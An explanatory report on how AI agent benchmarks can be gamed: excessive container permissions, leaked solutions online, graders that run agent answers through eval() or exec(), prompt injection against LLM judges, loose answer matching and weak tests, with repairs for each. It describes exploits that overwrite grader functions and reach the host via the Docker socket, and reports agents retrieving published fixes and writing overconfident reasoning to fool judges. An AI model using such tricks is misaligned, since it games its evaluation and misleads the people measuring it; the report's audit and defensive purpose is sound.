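In AgentBench, the program that handles the database tasks runs in a container as root, the account with unrestricted rights. The container can also access the Docker control socket, which is used to send commands to Docker on the host computer. Grading requires neither root access nor the socket, since it only compares answers with the result of a database query. These permissions don't raise the score of an agent that submits ordinary answers.

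However, the same program executes some of the agent's answers as code. That flaw alone was enough to pass all 300 database tasks. With access to the socket, the agent's code could also start new Docker containers on the evaluator's computer and use them to take over the machine, though Wang and colleagues' exploit only changed the scores.

Other benchmarks have similar combinations:

| Permission | What it added | Restriction |
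|---|---|---|
| Root in the agent's container | Agents could replace test tools in Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench | Use an ordinary account |
| Open internet access | Agents could download the labelled data behind MLE-bench | Allow only the hosts the task needs |
| Docker control socket | Code running in AgentBench's grader could control the host | Keep the socket out of the container |
| Privileged containers and administrator credentials | Code running in NetArena's grader could control the host or the computing cluster | Grant these rights only to tasks that need them |
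| Write access to a host directory | A false reward in FrontierSWE could survive a failed grading run | Give the agent read-only access |

Occasionally a permission alone can expose the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the fictional example of a benchmark that stores its answers on the host, outside the agent's container. This is normally safe, but here the container can reach Docker's control interface. The agent uses this access to start a second container with more permissions and reads the answers from the host's disk, without ever analysing the programs it was supposed to test.

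Wang and colleagues recommend checking permissions separately for each task, because a benchmark with one default tends to give every task the permissions that the most demanding task needs. The repaired MLE-bench still kept its internet connection, because some agents run inside the container and have to call their models over the network. A proxy that allowed only those calls would let these agents reach their models without giving them access to the rest of the web.

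### Tasks that need the internet

Closing the network works well when the task can be done offline. Jain reran SWE-bench Pro with the history sealed and almost all internet access blocked. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as documentation.

According to Jain, 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions used a retrieved fix, which works out to about 55% of all tasks. The drop in its score was only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without the fix.

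Cursor's network filter still let agents reach package registries, where programmers download software libraries, and a registry can contain the answer to a task. CAISI found that o3, an OpenAI model, had used a package manager to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read the corrected code. Evaluators could prevent this by giving agents a copy of the registry that contains nothing released after the date of the task.

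Poolside tried a narrower restriction and blocked GitHub. This worked for the SWE-bench family, but parts of the set-up and grading needed GitHub to install software, and agents had good reasons to use it, such as reading the source code of libraries a project depends on. With GitHub blocked, some agents searched web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, though not always successfully.

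Some tasks cannot be done offline. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task asks the agent to extract the moves of a computer game from a YouTube video, which it has to download. Adams and colleagues cite a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the same playthrough. They conclude that benchmark design alone cannot fix the problem, because an agent with network access will always be able to find leaked solutions.

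That conclusion holds for tasks whose solutions are public. If nobody has published the solution, an agent can search the whole web without finding it, which is one reason Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the tasks, which makes flaws harder for them to find.

Keeping tasks private doesn't settle what counts as cheating, either. In another Terminal-Bench task, which involved image rendering, an agent looked for similar problems and found the code of a small renderer on its author's website. The renderer had inspired the task, but the task was not a direct copy. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss the search as cheating, since recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. Whether such a search is cheating depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Jain advises evaluators to decide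 that first, design the agent's access around it and describe the set-up when they report a score.

Poolside also added a sentence to the SWE-bench Pro prompt that forbade using online solutions to the specific task or copying from other parts of the repository's history. In early tests, a version of its model that was especially prone to cheating cheated less often but didn't stop. The added sentence didn't make the environment more secure, but it meant that unclear rules could no longer excuse an agent that copied a solution.

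## Evaluators that execute or obey what the agent writes

An agent that cannot reach the answers or the grading programs can still exploit an evaluator that treats submissions as instructions. Ordinary grading software may run the submitted text as code, which Wang and colleagues call remote code execution. An LLM judge may follow directions in the text, which security researchers call prompt injection.

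Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks and rated code execution the most severe of their eight classes of flaw. It was the main flaw in two of the benchmarks, AgentBench and NetArena. They placed prompt injection towards the low end of their severity scale, and it wasn't the main flaw in any of the ten.

### Reading data by running it

An agent's answer usually arrives as text. If the answer is a list of three numbers, the evaluator receives a string of digits, commas and brackets and has to turn it into a list before comparing it with the expected one. Python's eval() function does this in one line by treating the string as a Python expression and returning its value. A related function, exec(), runs a whole program supplied as a string.

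A Python expression can call functions as well as describe data. Those functions can delete files, start other programs or change the evaluator's own code, with all the permissions of the process that called eval(). Developers can easily miss this because eval() returns the right list for every honest answer.

A safe parser turns text into data and never runs it as code, so it doesn't have to recognise malicious code. Python's ast.literal_eval() accepts numbers, strings, lists and a few other basic types, and json.loads() does the same for JSON, a common data format. Neither calls functions named in the text, so an answer containing code produces an error and the evaluator can mark it wrong. An evaluator that only needs a list works just as well with a safe parser. A very long input could still crash the parser, so the repaired AgentBench limits the length.

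Putting the agent in a separate container does not prevent this flaw, because the evaluator collects the agent's text and runs it in its own trusted environment.

### AgentBench: one answer changes every later grade

An answer to one of AgentBench's database tasks goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits its final answer through a tool call. The tool's definition says that the answer should be a list of strings.
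2. The program that processes results takes the first value in the call without checking its type.
3. If the value is a single string that starts and ends with square brackets, the program passes it to eval().
4. The program converts the result and the expected answer to a standard format, so that small differences in formatting don't matter, and compares them.

Wang and colleagues sent a bracketed string containing code that replaced two of the evaluator's functions. The replaced function for standardising values returned the same value for any input, so the current task passed. The replaced function for comparing answers always reported a match, so all later tasks passed too.

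The exploit carries over because the evaluator grades many tasks in one long-running process. Python looks up a function by its name each time a program calls it, and code inside the process can attach a different function to that name. The replacement stays until the process ends. A second, honest agent graded in the same process would also get full marks on the database tasks. The source files would not show the change, because it exists only in memory.

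The safe parser removes the cause of the exploit. Restarting the evaluator for each task would stop the exploit from spreading, but an agent could send the same string again on the next task.

### OSWorld: code that leaves the virtual machine

One OSWorld task concerns the list of favourite applications on a Linux desktop. The grader runs on the host computer and fetches the current setting from the agent's virtual machine. The returned text normally looks like a Python list, and the grader used eval() to parse it.

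The agent can store any text in that setting, including code. The code runs only when the grader evaluates the reply, and it runs on the host, outside the virtual machine that was supposed to contain the agent.

Only one of OSWorld's 369 tasks uses the favourite-apps check, but code running in the grader could overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks. Wang and colleagues report that their exploit passed all 369, but it also used other flaws, such as checks that accept files the agent fabricated. The total therefore doesn't show how many tasks an agent could pass by exploiting the favourite-apps check alone.

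### NetArena: when the answer is a program

In NetArena's MALT tasks, a model answers questions about a computer network, which the benchmark represents as a graph of devices and connections. For each question, the model writes a Python function that works on the graph. The evaluator ran this function and the reference solution with exec() inside its own process and compared the results.

NetArena's developers tried to guard against part of this danger with a filter that deleted any line beginning with "import", the usual way to load a Python module, but Python has other ways to load one. Wang and colleagues' exploit didn't need another module. It returned the same function for every question, and the code in that function replaced the evaluator's checking routine with one that always recorded a pass, so all 5,000 MALT tasks passed.

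MALT's answers are programs that have to be run, so a safe parser alone can't fix this flaw. The program should run in a separate process with few permissions and return only data, such as the finished graph, for the evaluator to parse and compare. The first repair removed the riskiest functions but still ran the agent's code in the evaluator's process, and the next exploit bypassed it by altering a graph library that the evaluator also used.

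The right replacement depends on what the evaluator needs from the text:

| Check | What the agent supplies | What the evaluator needs | Safe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench database tasks | Final answer | List of strings | Parser for plain values, with a type check |
| OSWorld favourite apps | Desktop setting | List of names | Parser for plain values, with a type check |
| Number puzzle in Terminal-Bench | Arithmetic expression | Its value | Small calculator that accepts only arithmetic |
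| WebArena page checks | Text that ends up in a function call | Result of a known function | Fixed list of five permitted functions |
| NetArena graph tasks | Python function | Graph that the function produces | Separate process that returns only data |

### An answer pasted into a judge's prompt

WebArena uses an LLM judge where a fixed rule would be too strict. For fuzzy matching, as WebArena calls it, the judge decides whether the agent's answer means the same as the reference answer. A similar check covers impossible tasks, where the agent should explain why the task cannot be done.

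The version that Wang and colleagues audited pasted the agent's answer directly into the judge's prompt, with nothing to mark where the answer began or ended. An agent could therefore submit text that looked like grading guidance, such as a claim that the rubric required a pass, and the judge might follow that text instead of grading it.

No equivalent of the safe parser exists for this flaw. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the text separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token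 from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it. David C thinks developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful but may never eliminate it.

Because their exploit answered in the judge's place, Wang and colleagues did not measure how often prompt injection works on WebArena.

Real judges also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. In one WebArena task, the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53, when the correct answer was 63 minutes, according to ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. In a passage Sayler quotes on a web forum, Zhu and colleagues estimated that WebArena's unvalidated judge overstated performance by 1.4–5.2%.

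### How often attacks mislead judges

Raina (2024) presented *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* as the first study of deliberate attacks on LLM judges. Raina searched for a short phrase that raised the score one judge gave to any text it was added to, then tried the phrase on other judges. In some cases, the new judge gave the maximum score whatever the text said. Judges that scored a single answer were much easier to mislead than judges that compared two.

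Stronger judges tested later had the same problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, added attacks to deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task and recorded how the judges' scores changed. Across seven attacks, the average success rate was 82.8% against GPT-5 and 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

Those rates sound worse than they are, because of how Li and colleagues define success. An attack succeeds if

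(*s*′ − *s*)/10 > *q*′ − *q*

where *s* and *s*′ are the judge's scores out of ten before and after the attack, and *q* and *q*′ are an automatic measure of the answer's quality. Any rise in the score counts if the quality stays the same, however small the rise. An attack can also count when the score doesn't move, if the added text makes the answer measurably worse. For GPT-5, the average gap between the two sides was 0.12, or just over one point out of ten. That would change a pass/fail verdict only for answers near the line. The gap was more than twice as large for gpt-oss-120B.

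Comparisons between two answers are easier to interpret, because the judge either picks the poor answer or doesn't. In a translation test with four judges, the strongest attack made them fail to choose the good answer about 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Averaged over three attacks, the failure rate was 74% for code summaries but only 28–31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Many WebArena questions also have a definite answer, and its judge is given the expected answer, so its failure rate may be even lower, but it can't be determined from these experiments.

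An answer can mislead a judge without containing any instruction. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrongly passed answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, at rates of up to 35%. A filter that looks for commands would let these answers through.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 recorded runs of web agents, some on WebArena tasks, and rewrote only the agents' written reasoning, leaving the clicks and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent chose 31 March as a check-in date instead of 30 March, and the rewritten reasoning claimed that the system had confirmed the correct date. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success, although its input still contained the evidence of the mistake.

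False claims of progress like this one led two of the nine judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, to pass 20–30 percentage points more of the failed runs. Judges that were better at interpreting images, such as o4-mini, were less affected. The same researchers also ran two live agents on 50 tasks and told one to write confidently and play down any problems. Both agents completed about the same number of tasks, but the judges put the confident one's success rate about 20 points above its true rate. An agent could pick up that style in training without intending to deceive.

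### Defences that lower the risk

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that give the judge a command from attacks that distort the content it is judging. Filters can catch commands by looking for typical phrases, while distorted content calls for comparing the verdicts of several models. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways, so even commands are hard to filter reliably.

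For benchmarks with LLM judges, Wang and colleagues' checklist first recommends delimiters, which mark where the agent's answer starts and stops. David C says that marking outside text in this way can help. But Li and colleagues found no benefit when they tested delimiters on translation. About 61% of attacks succeeded with delimiters, slightly more than without them. Reminding the judge of its instructions didn't help either.

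The defences that did make attacks less successful in that test also harmed the scoring of honest answers. Breaking the words of an answer into smaller pieces before the judge read it cut the success rate to 17%, but disrupted most of the judge's scoring of honest answers. Using another language model to detect attacks cut the rate by 32 points, to 27%, but rejected a third of honest answers. Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew which defence was in use. Benchmark code is often public, so developers should assume that an attacker would know.

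Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning worked somewhat better in *Gaming the Judge*. The warning cut the increase in false passes from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. More resistant judges also tended to reject more of the runs that had succeeded.

Structured verdicts require the judge to answer in a fixed format, such as a form with one field for pass or fail. This helps stop the harness from misreading a rambling reply, but it doesn't stop a misled judge from entering the wrong verdict. The harness can also still misread a reply that follows the format. WebArena's repaired judge must write a line with its final verdict, and the harness accepts that line anywhere in the reply. If the judge quoted an agent's answer that contained such a line, the harness might read the agent's verdict instead of the judge's.

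The checklist also includes extracting specific claims from the agent's work and judging only those. If the extraction step passes on whole sentences, they can still contain an attack, and if a language model does the extracting, an attack can mislead that model too. But if the step can pass on only a number or a date, instructions can't get through, and ordinary code can do the comparison.

Of these defences, only rule-based checks can remove the risk, and only for what the rule covers. If a task asks for the length of a journey, a rule that requires 63 minutes will reject every other duration, whatever else the answer says, as long as the judge cannot overrule it. The judge is then needed only for what the rule cannot check, such as whether an explanation makes sense, and an attack can still affect those judgements. David C similarly advises relying on fixed safeguards outside the model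 in other systems built on language models.

### A certain exploit and an uncertain one

A code-execution exploit works every time on a given version of the evaluator. If an agent takes over a persistent evaluator at task *k* of *n*, it gets credit for that task and every later one, *n* − *k* + 1 in total. The AgentBench exploit worked on the first database task, so all 300 passed.

An attack on the judge normally affects only one verdict, because the harness sends a new prompt for each task. If an agent solves nothing but attacks the judge on all *n* tasks, and each attack has a probability *p* of changing the verdict, it can expect about *np* passes. With 300 tasks and a 30% success rate, that is about 90 passes, which is still a large error, and the agent can cause it without knowing the judge's internals. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test on five models in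 which a simple direct command beat a more complex attack every time.

An auditor can prove that an evaluator executes the agent's text with one successful run. Measuring prompt injection takes repeated trials with the real judge, and the result applies only to that model and prompt. Li and colleagues found that the same attack on the same small model, Mistral-7B, succeeded 37.5% of the time with one widely used judging prompt and 96.25% with another. A developer who changes the judge's model or prompt therefore has to run the trials again.

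## Scoring rules that accept wrong or empty answers

An evaluator can give undeserved credit even if the agent cannot interfere with it and never sees the gold answer. In weak matching, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with the gold answer too loosely. In a logic gap, a path through the scoring code gives credit without checking the work. Forging a test report is deliberate, but an honest agent can benefit from either of these flaws by accident, for example if a rambling answer happens to contain the right number.

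### Matching that accepts too much

One of WebArena's text-matching rules passes any answer that contains the expected text. If the reference answer is "25", the rule correctly accepts "The order cost 25 dollars", but it also accepts "25 or possibly 40" because it ignores the rest of the answer. According to Zhu and colleagues, WebArena doesn't handle negation either, so an agent could pass by saying that the cost was not 25 dollars.

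An extreme example from Wang and colleagues is a single answer that lists the whole numbers up to 999, along with "yes", "no" and a few other common replies. It matches reference answers that are small numbers or a simple yes or no, and an agent can submit it without reading the question.

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, checks the final state of a database and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains a required piece of text. The text can be as short as "4". In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, an agent can pass by printing everything in the database, because the required text is somewhere in the output.

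Weak matching also occurs when an evaluator searches a log for evidence. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. CVE-Bench counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated agents' performance by 32.5%.

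Standardising answers before comparing them can erase real differences. AgentBench's database grader could treat the number zero and a missing value as the same answer. It also had a fallback rule that compared multi-row results as sets, ignoring repeated rows.

In these cases, the scoring rule wrongly treats any answer that contains the right text as correct. For short answers, Wang and colleagues recommend exact or near-exact matching, and they advise developers to test the scorer with answers that should fail. A separate field for the final answer would help, because the agent could then explain its answer elsewhere without affecting the comparison. Developers who use strict matching also have to tell the agent which format they expect. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about the answer's format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

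Agents that aren't trying to cheat seem to gain little from weak matching. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's text matching and LLM judge together overstated performance by at most 5.2%.

### Credit without a check

The validation function in FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of field-work tasks, gives full marks if the agent sent the last message in the conversation, whatever that message says. Wang and colleagues use the function as an example in the instructions for their auditing tool, but FieldWorkArena wasn't one of the ten benchmarks they audited, and they give no hack rate for it.

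Terminal-Bench's rule looks more careful. It passes a task if

every result in *R* is a pass

where *R* is the list of test results that the parser found. If *R* is empty, the condition is true, because the list contains no failure. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and Python's all() function follows the same convention. The list could be empty because the tests never started or because the parser recognised nothing in the log.

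A safer rule starts from the tests the task requires and checks that each one passed, so a missing result counts against the agent. SWE-bench's usual rule works this way. When a task has no pass-to-pass tests, the harness automatically passes that check, but this does little harm as long as the task has fail-to-pass tests. Wang and colleagues' exploit for Terminal-Bench worked by replacing a download program, so its success doesn't show how many tasks an agent could pass with an empty list.

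SkillsBench had about 13 tasks whose tests skipped themselves if the agent's output was missing. Pytest doesn't count a skipped test as a failure, so an agent that produced nothing could avoid failing.

MLE-bench uses a different metric for each Kaggle competition and runs them all with the same code. When a metric raised an error, this code logged a warning and returned no score, and later steps did not treat the missing score as a failure. An agent could cause the error by submitting a correctly formatted file with values the metric couldn't process. Wang and colleagues describe the outcome as a run that avoids failure. They got their 74 gold medals through a separate flaw that let them recover the labels.

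The effect of a missing score depends on how the evaluator calculates the average. Suppose an agent wins medals in 15 of the 75 competitions and gets no score in 25. Its medal rate is 20% if missing scores count as failures, but 30% if the evaluator leaves them out. Wang and colleagues warn in their checklist against dropping failed or crashed tasks from the total.

OSWorld includes some desktop tasks that cannot be done. The agent is supposed to recognise this and declare failure, and the grader gives full marks if that declaration is the agent's last action. It doesn't check whether the agent investigated the task or why it gave up. In the audit, an agent could pass 30 tasks this way without attempting them.

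The first repair required an agent to take at least three other actions before declaring failure. Wang and colleagues' next exploit waited three times, declared failure and passed 29 tasks. Waiting counts as an action, so taking three actions doesn't show that an agent has looked into the task.

| Benchmark | Mistaken assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| FieldWorkArena | An agent that sent the last message has finished the task | Check what the message says |
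| Terminal-Bench | The test run produced results | Require a pass from every expected test |
| SkillsBench | A test with nothing to examine can be skipped | Fail the task if the output is missing |
| MLE-bench | A grading error is not the submission's fault | Count a missing score as a failure and report unexpected errors |
| OSWorld | An agent that gives up has found the task impossible | Ask for the reason and check it |

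Asking an agent to explain why a task is impossible works only if the evaluator checks the explanation properly. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted empty explanations for such tasks. They report that an agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of WebArena's tasks.

Some logic gaps come from a badly chosen starting value. In NetArena's tasks on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the evaluator compared the number of mismatches after each step with the previous number. That previous number was initially set to infinity, so the first step always looked like an improvement. The repaired version uses the first real count as the baseline.

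### How much free passes add to a score

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the null agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks also passed 6.0% of its retail tasks. An agent that prints all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. τ-bench's pass^*k* measure, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts, is meant to penalise unreliable agents. It doesn't lower these figures, because an agent that does the same thing every time gets the same result for any *k*.

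These agents do no useful work, but a capable agent can collect the same passes on top of the tasks it solves. If an agent can pass a share *h* of the tasks without work, collects all of those passes and solves a share *p* of the rest, its reported score is

*S* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*p*

For OSWorld, *h* is 30/369, or about 8.1%. An agent that solves half of the other 339 tasks gets 169.5 passes from its own work and 30 free ones. Its score is 199.5/369, or 54.1%, which overstates its ability by 4.1 percentage points. The general formula for the excess is

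*S* − *p* = *h*(1 − *p*)

so weaker agents gain more. On OSWorld, an agent with *p* = 0.1 gains 7.3 points and one with *p* = 0.9 gains only 0.8.

The same calculation for other benchmarks, with *p* = 0.5 throughout, gives:

| Benchmark | How the agent gets free passes | *h* | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Does nothing | 4.4% | 52.2% |
| τ-bench retail | Does nothing | 6.0% | 53.0% |
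| OSWorld | Declares failure | 8.1% | 54.1% |
| τ-bench retail | Prints all the data | 9.6% | 54.8% |
| τ-bench airline | Does nothing | 38% | 69.0% |
| τ-bench airline | Prints all the data | 40% | 70.0% |

The formula gives the most an agent can gain, because a real agent may fail some tasks that it could pass by doing nothing. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the GPT-4o agent scored 35%, less than the null agent, so it must have failed some tasks that the null agent passed, perhaps by changing bookings that it should have left alone. These tasks do measure some restraint in an agent that can change bookings, but they can't distinguish that restraint from simply doing nothing.

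On OSWorld, an agent can earn full marks on impossible tasks without recognizing that they are impossible. It can try every task and declare failure whenever it gets stuck. This doesn't lower its score on the possible tasks where it gets stuck, because it would have failed those anyway.

Free passes can also change rankings if one agent gets them and another doesn't. Suppose agent A solves 50% of OSWorld's other tasks and declares failure when stuck, while agent B solves 55% but never declares failure. A scores 54.1%. B scores 0.919 × 55%, or 50.5%, and ranks below A even though it solves more of the other tasks. If both got all the free passes, B would rank higher, but its lead would shrink from 5 percentage points to 4.6.

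### Tests that pass wrong patches

A test suite can also accept an incorrect program, because it runs the program on only some of the inputs that matter. Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so they had no need to anticipate mistakes in other people's fixes.

One SWE-bench task is to make a function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values when it fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passes the original test because *x* and *y* are missing from the same rows, so the lengths match. If only an *x* value is missing, the lengths differ and the function raises an error.

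*UTBoost* found this case with a method that compares an agent's patch with the human fix:

1. Collect the agents' patches that passed the original tests.
2. Have GPT-4o write additional tests for the same issue.
3. Run the new tests on the human fix and on each agent's patch.
4. If the results differ, have two researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks had been inadequately tested. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, 23 tasks had been inadequately tested, and 170 of the 599 passing patches for them (28.4%) were wrong.

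The researchers also found defects in the parser that reads the test logs. In some Django logs, a test's name is on one line and its result is on the next, after a description. The parser mistook the description for the name, so one task's list of required tests included "Regression for #9362". Correcting the parser exposed 79 wrongly passed patches in Verified. The corrected parser and the new tests together exposed 169, and 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard changed rank.

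Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for wrong patches more aggressively. They distinguish coverage gaps, where no test runs the relevant code, from semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but doesn't notice that the result is wrong. Their method addresses both:

1. A language model reads the issue, the human fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the human fix, such as the exact wording of an error message.
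2. An analysis program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it. The model writes tests for the lines that no test has run.
3. The model writes altered versions of the human fix that contain subtle mistakes but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version is wrong or only different.
4. If a wrong version passes the new tests, the model adds a test to reject it. If a correct version fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

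This produced stronger tests for 50.2% of the Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 30 leading agents' 11,041 passing patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. *UTBoost*'s tests had lowered the same agent's score by only one point.

Yu and colleagues call this a 25-fold improvement on *UTBoost*, which they say strengthened the tests of 10 tasks. *UTBoost* reports 26 tasks, which would make the improvement slightly less than tenfold.

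SWE-ABS rejects many more patches than *UTBoost*, which could mean that it finds more real mistakes, that its tests are stricter than the issues justify, or both. Two people reviewed the differences that *UTBoost* found, whereas SWE-ABS relies on language models to decide which alternative fixes are correct. If the models mistake a valid fix for a wrong one, SWE-ABS adds a test that rejects correct patches.

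Yu and colleagues' main example shows how hard it can be to decide whether a patch is wrong. A Django issue asked for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, and the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with passwords of other types, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed the new one. The human fix handles more cases than those patches. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a programmer could reasonably say the patches did what it asked.

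Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored 45.89%, Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified. They chose only from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the result may not apply to the rest.

Extra tests don't help if their inputs cannot reveal the mistake. KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors and checks them against a reference program on random inputs. One of its functions subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero:

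*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x* − 2)

If every random input is below 2, the right output is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues also found that KernelBench varied the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or memory layout. After adding more varied tests, they concluded that KernelBench had overstated the rate of correct programs by 31%.

### Tests that reject correct work

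OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 largely to address the opposite problem, tests that could reject correct solutions. Some of the original tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. According to *UTBoost*, 93 professional developers reviewed the tasks.

According to Epoch AI, in 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks that had passed the review, choosing ones that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) still had tests that reject correct solutions. Wang and colleagues mistakenly cite the same audit as evidence that incorrect solutions can pass.

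The audit is compatible with the results of *SWE-ABS* because OpenAI and Yu and colleagues examined different samples. OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, where wrongly rejected solutions are most likely. Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed, so they could find only wrongly accepted ones. Neither rate applies to the whole benchmark, and the 59.4% would probably be lower among tasks that models usually solve.

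Tests can reject correct work even when the task has no programming error to fix. BIRD tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries by comparing the result of the agent's query with that of a reference query. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one valid query returns both and another returns only one. Zhu and colleagues consider both queries correct, but the queries' results don't match, so an agent can fail by writing a valid query that differs from the reference. Accepting either result or stating in the question how to handle ties would fix this.

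Errors in both directions can partly cancel out in the average. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, *a* the share of its failed attempts that the evaluator passes and *b* the share of its successful attempts that the evaluator rejects. The reported score is

*S* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

With *b* = 0, this is the earlier formula with *a* in place of *h*. Suppose *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%. An agent that solves 70% of the tasks scores 69%, which looks accurate even though the evaluator misjudges 13% of the tasks. An agent that solves 30% scores 41%, and one that solves 90% scores 83%, so the real gap of 60 points shrinks to 42. Fixing only one kind of error would make the 70% agent's score less accurate. It would fall to 63% if the evaluator stopped passing wrong work, or rise to 76% if it stopped rejecting correct work.

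## How the catalogues classify flaws

An evaluator can pass wrong work or reject correct work, and the published catalogues of benchmark flaws differ mainly in which of these errors they cover. BenchJack's eight classes describe ways for a dishonest agent to pass. BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit, two tools that use language models to look for mistakes in benchmarks, mostly cover problems that make an honest agent fail. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both kinds of error.

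### Where the categories came from

Wang and colleagues started from reports of reward hacking, such as IQuest-Coder-V1's copied fixes, and from flaws that Zhu and colleagues had documented. They identified a security cause for each incident, grouped the causes into eight classes and checked that the classes covered every incident they had reviewed. That check could hardly fail, since the classes came from the same incidents. Their audit of ten benchmarks with BenchJack didn't test whether the list was complete either, because BenchJack's instructions list the eight classes and require each finding to be labelled with one of them. BenchJack would have either missed a ninth kind of flaw or put it in the nearest class. Wang and colleagues accept that the list may not be exhaustive for new kinds of evaluation.

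Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after reviewing 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won awards at academic conferences. They also drew on earlier reports of flaws, good practice in software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The reporting part includes advice for developers who can't fully meet one of the other criteria. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting.

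BenchGuard's categories follow the four parts of a task: the instruction, the reference solution (or "ground truth"), the evaluator and the environment. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, refined the categories while auditing two scientific data analysis benchmarks, ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench. They suspect that many mistakes arise because task writers think the choices in their own solutions are obvious. One ScienceAgentBench instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the evaluator looks for the drugs' names, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Tu and colleagues expect web and desktop tasks to need further subcategories.

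Auto Benchmark Audit comes from a separate team, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, uses three categories to classify flaws in 168 benchmarks, which range from mathematics questions to agent tasks. The main text defines each category by the part of the task at fault and doesn't derive the categories from past incidents.

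| Catalogue | Categories | Source of the categories | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Isolation failure; answer exposure; code execution; prompt injection; weak matching; logic gaps; trust in untrusted output; excessive permissions | Reported reward hacking | Unclear instructions, broken environments, tests that reject correct work |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Task validity; outcome validity; reporting | 17 benchmarks, earlier reports, testing practice, experience | Severity ratings, evaluators that execute the agent's answer |
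| BenchGuard | **Ground truth:** wrong logic, wrong data handling, wrong format. **Evaluation:** bias against valid alternatives, mismatch with the instruction, incomplete coverage of valid outputs, wrong tolerance, unhandled randomness. **Instruction:** missing information, contradiction, impossible task. **Environment:** missing software, wrong paths, too few resources | Audits of two science benchmarks | Tampering with the evaluator, answer exposure |
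| Auto Benchmark Audit | Instruction; environment; evaluation | Parts of a task | Tampering with the evaluator, answer exposure |

Tu and colleagues also mention AgentSuite, a 2026 conference paper with its own taxonomy of issues and an automated pipeline that filters out flawed tasks.

### Honest and dishonest agents

Two of the teams examined SWE-bench Verified and found flaws that distort scores in opposite directions. BenchJack's exploit passes all 500 tasks without fixing a bug, so an agent that uses it can score far too high. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the tasks their tool had flagged, the average score rose by 9.9%, which suggests that agents that don't cheat had been scoring too low. Removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise the average, so the increase doesn't prove that every removed task was faulty.

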